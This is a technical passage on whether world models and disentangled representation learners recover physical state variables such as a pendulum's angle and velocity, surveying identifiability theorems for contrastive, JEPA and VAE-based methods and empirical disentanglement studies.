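Zhang and Maes and colleagues describe latent states with meaningful physical structure, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. Their probe results differ much less than their conclusions. If probe errors and true values have distributions of similar shape, a relative error of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to an R-squared of about $1-\varepsilon^2$. The velocity errors of 3 to 22% that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report then correspond to R-squared values of 0.95 or more. By this measure, those velocities are easier to decode than the ball's height in an optimistic study of Breakout, where the R-squared of 0.58 corresponds to a relative error of about 65%.

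The tests differ in how much accuracy they require. A small velocity error hardly lowers a probe's score, but it grows during a prediction. For example, consider a uniform 1 m pole balanced almost upright on a fixed pivot. If the encoder gets the pole's angular velocity wrong by 0.1 radians per second, gravity amplifies the error, and the predicted angle is off by about 7 degrees after 0.6 seconds, even with perfect dynamics from then on.

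The task also matters. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials on Push-T, where the block stops soon after the agent stops pushing it. A planner can do well there if it has the positions, which the latents encode accurately. On CartPole, the pole keeps swinging by itself, and the same kind of model earned a fifth of the reward it earned with the true state.

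## When can the physical state be recovered without labels?

A model can recover the physical state without labels if its designers can assume something about the world that wrong coordinates would violate. The rotated and twisted pendulum latents described earlier predicted the images as well as the physical coordinates did, and no such assumption excluded them. Several theories now exclude the twist, and some exclude the rotation too. Most of these theories require random disturbances in the motion itself, which many simulators lack.

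### Side information

Suppose two independent Gaussian factors both have a variance of 1 in one set of recordings, but variances of 4 and 1 in another. Rotating them by 45 degrees leaves them independent in the first set but gives them a correlation of 0.6 in the second. If a model is given the set each recording comes from, and must keep its latents independent within each set, it cannot use the rotated coordinates as its latents.

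The label of the set is an auxiliary variable $u$. Hyvärinen and Morioka used time for this purpose in 2016, training a network to tell which segment of a recording a sample came from. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built the idea into a VAE called iVAE by letting the prior over the latents depend on $u$. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, restate the assumptions for a system that changes over time:

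- Different states always produce different observations, and the observation map is smooth.
- Given the current state and $u$, the next values of the coordinates are independent of each other.
- The log-density of each next value is a sum of fixed functions of that value, with weights that depend on the current state and $u$.
- These weights vary enough across situations.

Under these assumptions, each latent coordinate is an invertible function of a different true coordinate, but we don't know which one. A latent coordinate could be $-2\omega$ or $\omega^3$, but not $\theta+\omega$.

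The last assumption is demanding. For a Gaussian coordinate $s$, the fixed functions are $s$ and $s^2$, so both its mean and its variance must change. If only the means change and all variances are equal, rotated coordinates are still independent, so the rotation remains possible. With $d$ Gaussian coordinates, the weights can vary enough only if the data cover at least $2d+1$ situations.

A pendulum also violates the independence assumption. A random push changes its velocity and therefore its next angle, so its next velocity and next angle are correlated.

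### Telling true successors from random frames

Contrastive learning can recover a state whose coordinates influence each other, if the noise is simple enough. Gonzalez Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2025) developed this approach in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*.

Let the state follow $s' = f(s) + \text{noise}$, where the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance at every state, in units that make this covariance the identity. A network scores pairs of frames and learns to distinguish true successors from random frames. The best possible score is the logarithm of $p(s'|s)/p(s')$, up to a term that depends only on $s$.

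Let $h(s) = \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{obs}(s))$ be the map from a state to its latent state, and $F(s)$ the latent that the model predicts from $s$. If the score is the negative squared prediction error, halved and corrected for how common the second frame is, then a perfect classifier satisfies

$$\|h(s') - F(s)\|^2 = \|s' - f(s)\|^2 + c(s).$$

Expand both sides and subtract the same equation for a reference state $s_0$. The terms that depend only on $s'$ cancel, which leaves

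$$h(s')\cdot\big(F(s)-F(s_0)\big) = s'\cdot\big(f(s)-f(s_0)\big) + \text{a term without } s'.$$

With $d$ different choices of $s$, this gives $d$ linear equations for $h(s')$. If the vectors $F(s)-F(s_0)$ are linearly independent, $h(s')$ is a linear function of $s'$ plus a constant. Substituting this into the original equation shows that the linear part is a rotation or reflection. The learned dynamics are then the true dynamics in the rotated or reflected coordinates.

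So the twist is impossible, even if $f$ is nonlinear and couples angle and velocity. This result requires assuming that noise acts on every coordinate.

### Why a Gaussian world rules out the twist

A JEPA does not compare true successors with random frames. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that it can still recover the state up to a rotation, in a particular kind of world. The $d$ coordinates of the state are independent and standard normal, and each changes between two views according to

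$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh standard normal noise. Every coordinate drifts towards zero while random pushes keep its variance at 1. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values.

Their objective is that of LeJEPA, in an idealised form:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\,\|h(s') - h(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

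With no action and no predictor, training only keeps the latents of successive frames close together, while the constraint prevents collapse. Each latent coordinate has variance 1, so it adds $2(1-c)$ to the loss, where $c$ is the correlation between its values in successive frames. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the features that change least from frame to frame.

To find these features, Klindt and colleagues use Hermite polynomials:

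$$\mathrm{He}_1(s) = s, \qquad \mathrm{He}_2(s) = s^2-1, \qquad \mathrm{He}_3(s) = s^3-3s, \;\dots$$

For a standard normal $s$, these are uncorrelated with each other, and any function of $s$ with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The transition shrinks each one by its own factor. For the cubic, averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{He}_3(s')\,|\,s] = \rho^3 s^3 + 3\rho(1-\rho^2)s - 3\rho s = \rho^3\,\mathrm{He}_3(s).$$

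The general rule follows from the function $\exp(ts - t^2/2) = \sum_k t^k\,\mathrm{He}_k(s)/k!$, whose power series in $t$ contains all the polynomials. Replacing $s$ by $s'$ and averaging over the noise gives $\exp(\rho t s - (\rho t)^2/2)$, the same function with $\rho t$ in place of $t$. Comparing the coefficients of $t^k$ shows that the degree-$k$ polynomial shrinks by a factor of $\rho^k$. With several coordinates, the polynomials multiply and their degrees add, so $s_1 s_2$ has degree 2 and shrinks by a factor of $\rho^2$.

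If a fraction $w_k$ of a latent coordinate's variance has degree $k$, the correlation between its successive values is

$$c = w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho,$$

with equality only if $w_1 = 1$. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation and raises the loss. For $\rho = 0.95$ the costs are:

| Latent coordinate | Correlation between successive values | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.10 |
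| Quadratic | 0.90 | 0.195 |
| Cubic | 0.86 | 0.285 |
| Twisted by $(\pi/2)r$ | at most 0.89 | at least 0.23 |

The last row is the twist from the earlier pendulum example. Its linear part accounts for 32% of the variance, matching the linear probe's score there. The rest has degree 3 or higher, because a twisted coordinate changes sign when the state does and so contains no even degrees. The twist keeps the latents Gaussian but more than doubles the loss.

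Every latent coordinate is therefore linear in the state at the optimum. The covariance constraint then restricts the map to $h(s) = Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as given.

The proof assumes that every coordinate has the same $\rho$. If the coordinates change at different speeds, the fastest must be less than twice as fast as the slowest, which means $\rho_{\text{fast}} > \rho_{\text{slow}}^2$. Otherwise the square of the slow coordinate changes less than the fast coordinate, and the model encodes that square instead of the fast coordinate.

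It can also help if the physical quantities change at different speeds. An older method, slow feature analysis, finds the feature that changes most slowly, removes everything that depends on it, and repeats. According to Klindt and colleagues, Sprekeler and colleagues showed in 2014 that this recovers independent quantities one at a time, each up to a monotonic function, if their speeds differ. But errors accumulate at every step, and the method quickly gets worse as the number of quantities grows.

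### What if the state is not Gaussian?

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent coordinates and additive noise, the linear guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. For a coordinate with density $p$ and constant noise strength $K$, the average drift in continuous time is $K(\log p)'(s)$. A linear feature can be the slowest only if this drift is proportional to $-s$, which makes $\log p$ a downward-opening parabola and the distribution Gaussian.

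For other distributions, the slowest feature is a curved but monotonic function of $s$. For example, if a coordinate wanders between two walls and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its slowest feature is $\cos(\pi s)$. A linear probe for $s$ would still score about 0.99 on this feature, so the latents can remain nearly linear in $s$ even without the guarantee.

Even when the distribution is Gaussian, the transition must also be linear. Klindt and colleagues mention a rule that flips the sign of small values and leaves large ones unchanged. This rule keeps the distribution Gaussian but changes the slowest features.

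Real training also never reaches the exact optimum. Let $\delta$ be the excess of the loss over that of the best linear map with the same total variance, and let $\varepsilon$ be the distance of the latents' covariance from the identity. With $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$, some rotation or reflection $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(s) - Qs\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2.$$

For $\rho = 0.95$, an excess loss of 0.01 and a covariance error of 0.05 give $D \approx 0.105$ and a bound of about 0.13, summed over all coordinates. Small excess losses matter because successive frames are so similar that even a poor feature changes little between them.

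### From artificial worlds to a robot arm

When Klindt and colleagues generated data that satisfied the assumptions, recovery was almost perfect. They passed Gaussian states of 2 to 4,096 dimensions through an invertible network and trained an encoder with a matching design. Up to 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe scored above 0.999 on the learned latents, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 on the raw observations. At 4,096 dimensions the score fell to 0.66, but it returned to 0.999 when they increased the batch size from 256 to 1,024. A contrastive objective scored 0.73 at that size, lower than the raw observations.

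The experiments also varied the size of the latent state, which a designer has to choose without knowing the true number of dimensions. When the true state had eight coordinates and the model had fewer than eight latents, the model kept some directions of the state and dropped the others. Using more than eight latents did not improve recovery.

The more realistic test used images of Reacher, the simulated arm with two joints. In one condition, the researchers drew Gaussian joint angles and rendered pairs of images that followed the assumed transition, so the arm did not move under its own dynamics. A linear probe scored 0.95 for $\rho$ of 0.9 or more, and 0.67 for $\rho = 0.3$. In the other condition, the pairs came from recorded episodes of a trained agent:

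| Frames between the two images | Linear probe, one joint | Linear probe, other joint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The rule about speeds explains part of this. The reported correlations violate it at separations of up to 8 frames, and at 1 and 2 frames the faster joint disappears from the latents. At separations of 16 frames or more, the joints satisfy the rule, but recovery is still worse than in the Gaussian condition. Klindt and colleagues point out that the recorded angles were not Gaussian and wrapped around at the joint limits.

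Even the successful condition recovered only half of a physical state, because the two latents represented joint angles and the experiment did not include velocities.

### Do the assumptions fit a pendulum?

The Gaussian assumption is reasonable for a pendulum with small swings, friction and random pushes, because its position $p$ and scaled velocity $u$ can be independent and normally distributed at any one moment. But they are not independent over time, because the velocity determines how the position changes.

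This changes which features are slowest. Suppose the pendulum has a period of 2 seconds and the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, so that the state turns by 18 degrees between frames. Suppose also, for simplicity, that friction and random pushes act equally on $p$ and $u$, with $\rho = 0.99$. The correlation between successive positions is then $0.99\cos 18° \approx 0.94$, which gives a loss of 0.12. The squared amplitude $p^2+u^2$ changes only through friction and pushes, so its correlation is $\rho^2 \approx 0.98$ and its loss is 0.04. A degree-4 function of the amplitude has a loss of 0.08.

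The objective without a predictor therefore favours the size of the swing over the position of the pendulum. If training enforced only the covariance constraint, the only one used in the proof for the Gaussian world, the best two latents would both describe the amplitude, and neither would show where the pendulum is in its swing. Requiring the latents to be jointly Gaussian would exclude this pair, because two smooth functions of one number cannot fill the plane.

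A predictor solves this problem, because the model no longer needs features that stay the same, only features that it can predict. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* proves a version of the theorem for such models. In the linear dynamics described earlier, $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$, the matrix $A$ may couple the coordinates as a pendulum does. Let $R$ be the covariance of the predictable part, $As_t + Ba_t$. The model recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection if

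$$\lambda_{\min}(R) > \lambda_{\max}(R)^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The left side is the predictable share of variance in the least predictable direction of the state. The right side is the most that any nonlinear feature can reach. In the simplified pendulum the two numbers are 0.98 and 0.96, so the condition holds.

The condition holds less easily in a realistic case. Random pushes change the velocity directly and the position only through the velocity, so over a short time step the position is almost perfectly predictable. If 2% of the velocity's variance is unpredictable and almost none of the position's is, the left side is 0.98 and the right side is nearly 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Recovery may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the paper's experiments the errors changed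 smoothly as the margin passed through zero.

Without noise, both sides equal 1 and the condition fails. The more basic problem is that prediction error cannot rule out twisted coordinates in a deterministic world, as the earlier pendulum example showed. The same problem arises in a standard simulator with deterministic physics and known actions.

All these theorems also assume that the observation determines the state. A single image does not show velocity, so the encoder needs several frames to recover it. The assumption that angles are Gaussian fails when a controller keeps a pendulum upright or lets it swing all the way round.

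### Actions have to vary

A model can recover the state without learning what actions do. Suppose a controller always applies a torque proportional to the pendulum's angle. For small swings, gravity's torque is also nearly proportional to the angle, so the data determine only the sum of the two effects. A model could attribute any share of the motion to the motor.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* makes this precise for a controller that mixes a fixed response to the state with random exploration:

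$$a_t = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,K s_t + \sigma\eta_t.$$

For any $\sigma > 0$, a perfect model learns the separate effects of state and action. But an imperfect model can have an error of $\delta$ on the controller's own actions and an error of $\delta/\sigma^2$, which is 100 times as large when $\sigma = 0.1$, on actions that vary freely around the controller's average response. At $\sigma = 0$, the data determine only the combined matrix $A+BK$.

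Low prediction error on recorded episodes is weak evidence that a model will correctly predict the effects of new actions, especially if the recordings come from a skilled controller that rarely explores.

### States on circles and spheres

If a pendulum swings all the way round, its angles lie on a circle, so a Gaussian is the wrong distribution for them. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theorem of Klindt and colleagues to such spaces. In this version, the state follows a random walk on a curved surface, and training pushes the latents towards the states' distribution on that surface. The state can be recovered linearly only if the coordinates of the surrounding space all change equally slowly, and more slowly than every other feature.

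A circle with uniformly distributed angles meets this requirement. The slowest features are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and the next ones, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, decay four times as fast. If the correlation for $\cos\theta$ is 0.95, the correlation for $\cos 2\theta$ is $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$. A nonlinear latent of variance 1 has a loss of at least 0.37, compared with 0.195 in the Gaussian world, so the circle separates linear from nonlinear features better than a Gaussian does.

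Nicollier and colleagues tested matching and mismatched distributions on images of three systems: a robot that moves in a plane, an object seen from all directions, and an arm with two joints that turn freely. The states of the arm lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, because each joint contributes a circle. The scores come from linear probes for the true state:

| True states | Gaussian latents | Latents on a sphere | Latents on a torus |
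|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian position | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction (sphere) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles (torus) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The 0.996 for the torus is the average of the five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged 0.597, possibly because they encoded only one of the two angles. Their training loss was higher, so a researcher could have recognised the failures without labels.

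The Gaussian latents in this comparison had only two dimensions, too few to represent the four coordinates of a torus linearly. Another experiment, on pairs of spheres with 128 dimensions in total, gave the Gaussian model enough dimensions. That model reached 0.79, while the model with the matching distribution reached 0.97.

However, choosing the matching distribution requires knowing in advance whether each quantity is an angle, a direction or a position. The theory also does not cover a swinging pendulum, whose angle changes according to its velocity rather than as a random walk.

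### From a mixture to single coordinates

A rotation still mixes the physical quantities, and it cannot be detected from a Gaussian distribution. *DSReg* instead uses the set of observed variables that each latent affects, called the latent's footprint. The method starts from latents that already match the state up to a rotation, then searches for the further rotation that minimises the number of dependencies between latents and observed variables.

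In the earlier cart-and-pole example, the cart's position affects both objects in the image and the pole's angle affects only the pole, so counting each object once per latent gives three dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, both latents affect both objects, which gives four. The method would therefore choose the physical coordinates here, whereas squared pixel error led a VAE to mix them.

*DSReg* proves that this recovers every coordinate up to order and sign if no two footprints are equal and no dependencies cancel. In pixel space, equal footprints are common. If a ball can go anywhere, its horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel, and so do the positions of two balls that share the same space.

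Angle and velocity violate the assumption about cancellation. If each observation consists of two successive frames of a pendulum with small swings, the later frame depends on $p$ and the earlier one depends on a fixed combination of $p$ and $u$. In physical coordinates there are three dependencies, because $p$ affects both frames and $u$ affects only the earlier one. If a rotation makes one latent equal to the combination of $p$ and $u$, that latent affects both frames and the other affects only the later one. This also gives three dependencies, so the count does not favour the physical coordinates.

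Sandilya and colleagues tried to recover physical quantities as separate coordinates from an existing video generator. They froze a diffusion model, which generates video by removing noise step by step, and trained a small network on its internal features, using time or other side information as the auxiliary variable. They tested this on videos of a falling body, a robot and a walking two-legged robot. In the variant based on time segments, a nonlinear probe recovered the state with an R-squared of at least 0.998 on all three. But when they paired each latent coordinate with one physical quantity, the average correlation was only 0.63 to 0.69.

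The correlation could be low even if each latent depended on only one quantity. If a latent were the cube of a normally distributed velocity, which the theory allows, the correlation would be 0.77, compared with 0.71 for a latent that mixed two quantities equally. The observed values are below both, so the latents may both mix and distort the quantities, or distort them more strongly than a cube does. Either way, an engineer could not read a physical quantity from a single latent without further work.

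### Names, units and sign

Even if a method recovered every coordinate separately, the latents would be unlabeled. For example, latent 3 might rise by 1 whenever the pendulum's angle falls by one standard deviation. Nothing in the latent state would show that latent 3 represents an angle, that one unit is 20 degrees, or that positive values mean left.

The known states needed to recover physical quantities depend on how the latents relate to those quantities. If the latents are rotated and rescaled physical coordinates, a few frames with known states are enough to find the linear map. If the averages are also unknown, this takes at least one more frame than there are coordinates. If each latent is an unknown curved function of a quantity, the known states have to cover that quantity's whole range.

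The dynamics can partly identify the physical state. If one latent's rate of change is proportional to another latent, the first is probably a position and the second its velocity. But if $\theta(t)$ is a possible motion of a free pendulum, so is $-\theta(t)$, and for small swings so is $2\theta(t)$. The equation of motion therefore doesn't fix the sign or, for small swings, the scale. A motor with a known direction would fix the sign, since positive torque accelerates the pendulum in the positive direction. Large swings would fix the scale, because gravity's torque is proportional to $\sin\theta$ only if $\theta$ is in radians.

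## Do disentangled latents match physical quantities?

The theories in the previous section guarantee recovery only under strict assumptions, while research on disentanglement is more experimental. Most methods add a penalty to the VAE objective that favours statistically independent coordinates, in the hope that each will follow one underlying factor. On simple images, the outcome depends heavily on the random seed. Training on pairs of images that share some factors works much more reliably. But physical variables often depend on each other, in which case the penalty discourages the coordinates an engineer wants.

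### How the objective favours independence

The β-VAE, from 2017, changes the VAE objective by a single number. It multiplies the KL term by a weight $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, explain why this can help. Let $n$ be the number of a training image, and let $q(z)$ be the average of the encoder's distributions over all images. For each latent vector,

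$$\log\frac{q(z|n)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|n)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \log\frac{\prod_j q(z_j)}{p(z)}.$$

Averaging over images and latents turns the left side into the KL term and the right side into three penalties:

- The mutual information between $z$ and $n$ measures how much the latent state reveals about which image it came from.
- The total correlation is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent of each other. For two Gaussian coordinates with correlation $r$, it equals $-\tfrac12\log(1-r^2)$, which is 0.22 nats for $r = 0.6$ and 0.83 nats for $r = 0.9$.
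- The per-coordinate KL terms measure how far each coordinate's distribution is from the prior.

Chen and colleagues attribute the success of the β-VAE to its penalty on total correlation. But a large $\beta$ also penalises mutual information, so the latents carry less information about the image. If the decoder has a fixed variance $\tau^2$, dividing the objective by $\beta$ shows that a β-VAE has the same optimum as an ordinary VAE with variance $\beta\tau^2$. In the earlier example of a 4-pixel ball, encoding the ball was worthwhile only if $\tau^2$ was below about 0.29. With $\beta = 4$, the limit falls to about 0.07.

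The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues largely avoids this drawback by applying $\beta$ only to the total correlation. FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih developed independently, has an equivalent objective but needs an extra network to estimate the total correlation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the β-TCVAE had the highest median disentanglement score, although some of its runs scored poorly. It also modelled the images better than the β-VAE at large $\beta$.

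Given the impossibility theorem described earlier, independence alone cannot explain the good runs. Something else, such as the encoder's separate noise for each coordinate, must favour the true factors.

### How do researchers score disentanglement?

The mutual information gap (MIG), also from Chen and colleagues, compares the two latents that carry the most information about each factor. With $K$ known factors $v_k$, it is

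$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k) - I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are those two latents, $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. A score of 1 means that one latent determines the factor and no other latent carries any information about it.

DCI Disentanglement asks how many factors each latent helps to predict. A researcher trains a predictor for every factor and measures how important each latent is to it. If a share $r_k$ of a latent's total importance belongs to factor $k$, the latent scores

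$$1 + \frac{\sum_k r_k \log r_k}{\log K}.$$

A latent's score is 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for predicting all of them. The overall score is the average of these scores, with more weight given to more important latents.

The two scores can give conflicting results for an angle. Suppose a cart's position $c$ has eight equally likely values, and its pole's angle $\theta$ is equally likely to be any of eight equally spaced values round the full circle, independently of $c$. Each quantity has an entropy of 3 bits. Let the noiseless latent state be $(c, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The cosine takes five values, with probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, so it carries 2.25 bits about the angle, and so does the sine.

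| Quantity | Bits in $c$ | Bits in $\cos\theta$ | Bits in $\sin\theta$ | Gap divided by 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart's position | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pole's angle | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

The MIG is the average of the last column, 0.5. DCI Disentanglement is 1, because no latent helps to predict both quantities. If we delete the sine, the gap for the angle rises to 2.25/3 and the MIG to 0.875, even though the latent state no longer shows whether the pole leans left or right. The MIG therefore gives a lower score to the encoding that a full circle needs. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study described next, also warns that such scores do not always agree.

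### Luck matters more than the method

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE, on seven data sets of simple images with known factors. They trained each method on each data set at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

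Good runs are also hard to recognise without labels, because measures that don't need them, such as reconstruction error, the KL term and total correlation, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Settings did not transfer well either. When Locatello and colleagues chose a setting by its score on one data set, it did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials on the same data set with a new seed. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when they also judged the result by a different score.

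They also found a problem with using the encoder's mean as the latent state, as researchers usually do. The penalties apply to latents sampled with noise, and stronger penalties generally made the sampled coordinates less correlated with each other but their means more correlated. This can happen if a nearly unused coordinate has a mean of 0.01 times the cart's position and a noise spread of 1. Its samples are almost uncorrelated with the position, but its mean is perfectly correlated with the position and therefore with any other coordinate's mean that tracks it.

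Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that models with higher disentanglement scores need fewer labelled examples for later tasks. They caution that this might change with methods that disentangle more reliably.

### Pairs of images that share factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) trains models on pairs of images. In its theory, the two images in a pair share the values of all but $k$ independent factors, and those $k$ factors take newly drawn values in the second image. The model is given $k$ but not which factors changed. If the sets of shared factors vary enough from pair to pair, every model that reproduces the distribution of pairs is disentangled, up to the order of the coordinates and an invertible function of each.

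The earlier example of a ball with independent horizontal and vertical positions shows why pairs help. In that example's entangled coordinates, moving the ball sideways changed both latents. A model that changes exactly one latent per pair therefore cannot use those coordinates to produce a pair in which the ball moves only sideways.

Their algorithm, Ada-GVAE, does not require $k$ as an input. It encodes both images and computes the KL divergence between the two encoder distributions for each coordinate. It treats a coordinate as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences, and replaces the two distributions for that coordinate with an average. If the divergences are 3.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the midpoint is 1.55, so only the first coordinate can differ between the images.

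On five data sets, including photographs of a real robot arm, this method consistently beat the methods trained on single images. It usually worked best with $\beta = 1$, so it did not need the extra pressure towards independence. Locatello and colleagues could also pick good models without labels by choosing those with low reconstruction loss on the pairs.

However, the pairs were constructed from data sets with known factors. The algorithm's rule for finding shared coordinates assumes that at least one factor stayed the same within each pair. A video of a swinging pendulum offers few such pairs, because angle and velocity both change between almost any two frames.

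### Sparse changes and known interventions

*Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) uses consecutive video frames instead of constructed pairs. It presents evidence that changes in natural scenes are sparse, meaning most factors hardly change from one frame to the next while a few change a lot. Its model, SlowVAE, builds this sparsity into the prior and can provably recover the factors up to their order and sign if its assumptions hold.

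A sparsity penalty can rule out a rotation because it depends on the absolute size of each change rather than its square. If one factor changes by 1, the penalty is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same change moves two coordinates by 0.71 each, and the penalty rises to 1.41. A squared penalty would be 1 in both cases.

This preference disappears for a pendulum with small swings. In the earlier coordinates, position $p$ and scaled velocity $u$, the state moves around a circle in steps of equal length. Over a full swing, the steps point equally in every direction, so the average penalty is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ times the step length however we rotate the axes.

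The method in *CITRIS* (2022) requires the experimenter to intervene and record which variables each intervention targets. It assumes that every variable depends only on variables from the previous frame. Separating two variables requires data with interventions that affect one and not the other, according to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023). Even then, the guarantee of separation covers only the part of each variable that responds to the interventions.

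These conditions are hard to meet in a mechanical system. If someone sets a pendulum's velocity to 1 radian per second and the next frame comes 0.1 seconds later, the angle has changed by about 6 degrees by then. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out, CITRIS fails to find the causal structure when effects occur within a single time step. A successor, iCITRIS, allows such effects but requires interventions that override a variable's usual causes. A motor doesn't override gravity, because its torque only adds to gravity's.

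CITRIS has worked on several visually complex synthetic data sets, but in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), it failed to recover the true factors of a simple physical apparatus. It also failed on synthetic images of the same system, so imperfections in the real photographs cannot be the only cause. The paper could not determine the exact reason.

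### Physical variables often depend on each other

Suppose a camera records a pendulum that always swings with the same energy. In suitable units, its position $p$ and velocity $u$ satisfy $p^2 + u^2 = 1$, so the position determines the velocity up to its sign. Over a full swing, the two are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. If an encoder represents both with a spread of 0.01, their total correlation is about 2.3 nats, which a β-TCVAE with $\beta = 6$ penalizes by about 14 nats.

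The model can avoid the penalty by using one coordinate for the phase, which is how far round the circle the pendulum has moved. The phase determines both position and velocity, so the other coordinates can be pure noise. The phase coordinate has to jump at some point on the circle, but its total correlation with the others is zero.

If the recordings sample the pendulum at random moments, varying its energy makes its position and scaled velocity independent only when both are Gaussian. The amplitude and phase of the swing are independent for any distribution of energies, so the penalty generally favours them over position and velocity. Amplitude and phase are meaningful physical quantities, but an engineer who wants to limit the pendulum's speed would have to calculate the speed from both.

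Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove that if the true factors are dependent but the model's prior is independent, the model can match the distribution of images perfectly only if its latents are entangled. The proof assumes a smooth invertible map between the distribution of the true factors and the prior. If each factor had its own independent latent, the model would also generate combinations of factors that the data rarely or never contain.

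To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues introduced a linear correlation between two factors in data sets where all factors had been independent. They trained the same six methods that Locatello and colleagues had trained. A smaller spread $\sigma$ around the line means a stronger correlation, and a higher score means the latents of the two factors are harder to separate.

| Data set and correlated factors | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.4$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ | No correlation |
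|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two degrees of freedom of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The effect was large for Shapes3D and much smaller for the robot arm. In Shapes3D models trained on data where size and azimuth were strongly correlated, one latent typically followed their joint change, and another followed deviations from it. The usual disentanglement scores did not show this because they average over all factors.

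Chen and colleagues had been more optimistic. Their β-TCVAE could still separate two factors of a face's pose when the factors were dependent, though less often than when they were independent. But the dependence was mild, since the most common combination of the two factors was only four times as likely as the rarest.

Träuble and colleagues also found that the entangled latents still contained usable information. One model could reconstruct combinations of size and azimuth that were absent from its training data. A linear regression fitted to 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it to 0.15. Training on pairs that differed in one factor often gave perfect DCI scores, even with strong correlations. This result is encouraging for physics, but the pairs again came from known factors. At a fixed energy, two states with the same position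 can differ only in the sign of their velocity.

### Object slots separate things, not properties

Some models divide the latent state into slots, one vector for each object. This partly solves the problem for a cart with a pole, because the cart's position and the pole's angle may be in different slots. But angle and velocity can still mix inside the pole's slot, because the change of coordinates described earlier also applies there.

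Slots can still make planning easier. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) describes Causal-JEPA, which groups the features of a frozen image encoder into slots. Training hides an object's whole trajectory, so the model has to infer that object's state from the other objects. On the block-pushing task Push-T, Causal-JEPA succeeded 88.67% of the time, compared with 60.67% for a slot-based model trained without this masking. This improvement in planning does not show which number in a slot stands for an angle.

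### Disentanglement inside world models

World models offer two signals that collections of still images lack, namely actions and rewards. IFactor, from 2023, uses both to divide the latent state into four blocks. For a motor-driven pendulum that earns a reward for staying upright, the blocks could contain the following:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can influence it | Angle and angular velocity | A light that shows whether the motor is on |
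| The agent cannot influence it | Gusts of wind | Clouds in the background |

According to Jha and colleagues, the theory behind IFactor proves that the blocks are identifiable even when they influence each other. The theory also shows that an agent needs every variable that affects the reward, including those it cannot influence. But the proof does not show that variables within a block can be separated, and both variables of the pendulum's physical state belong to the same block.

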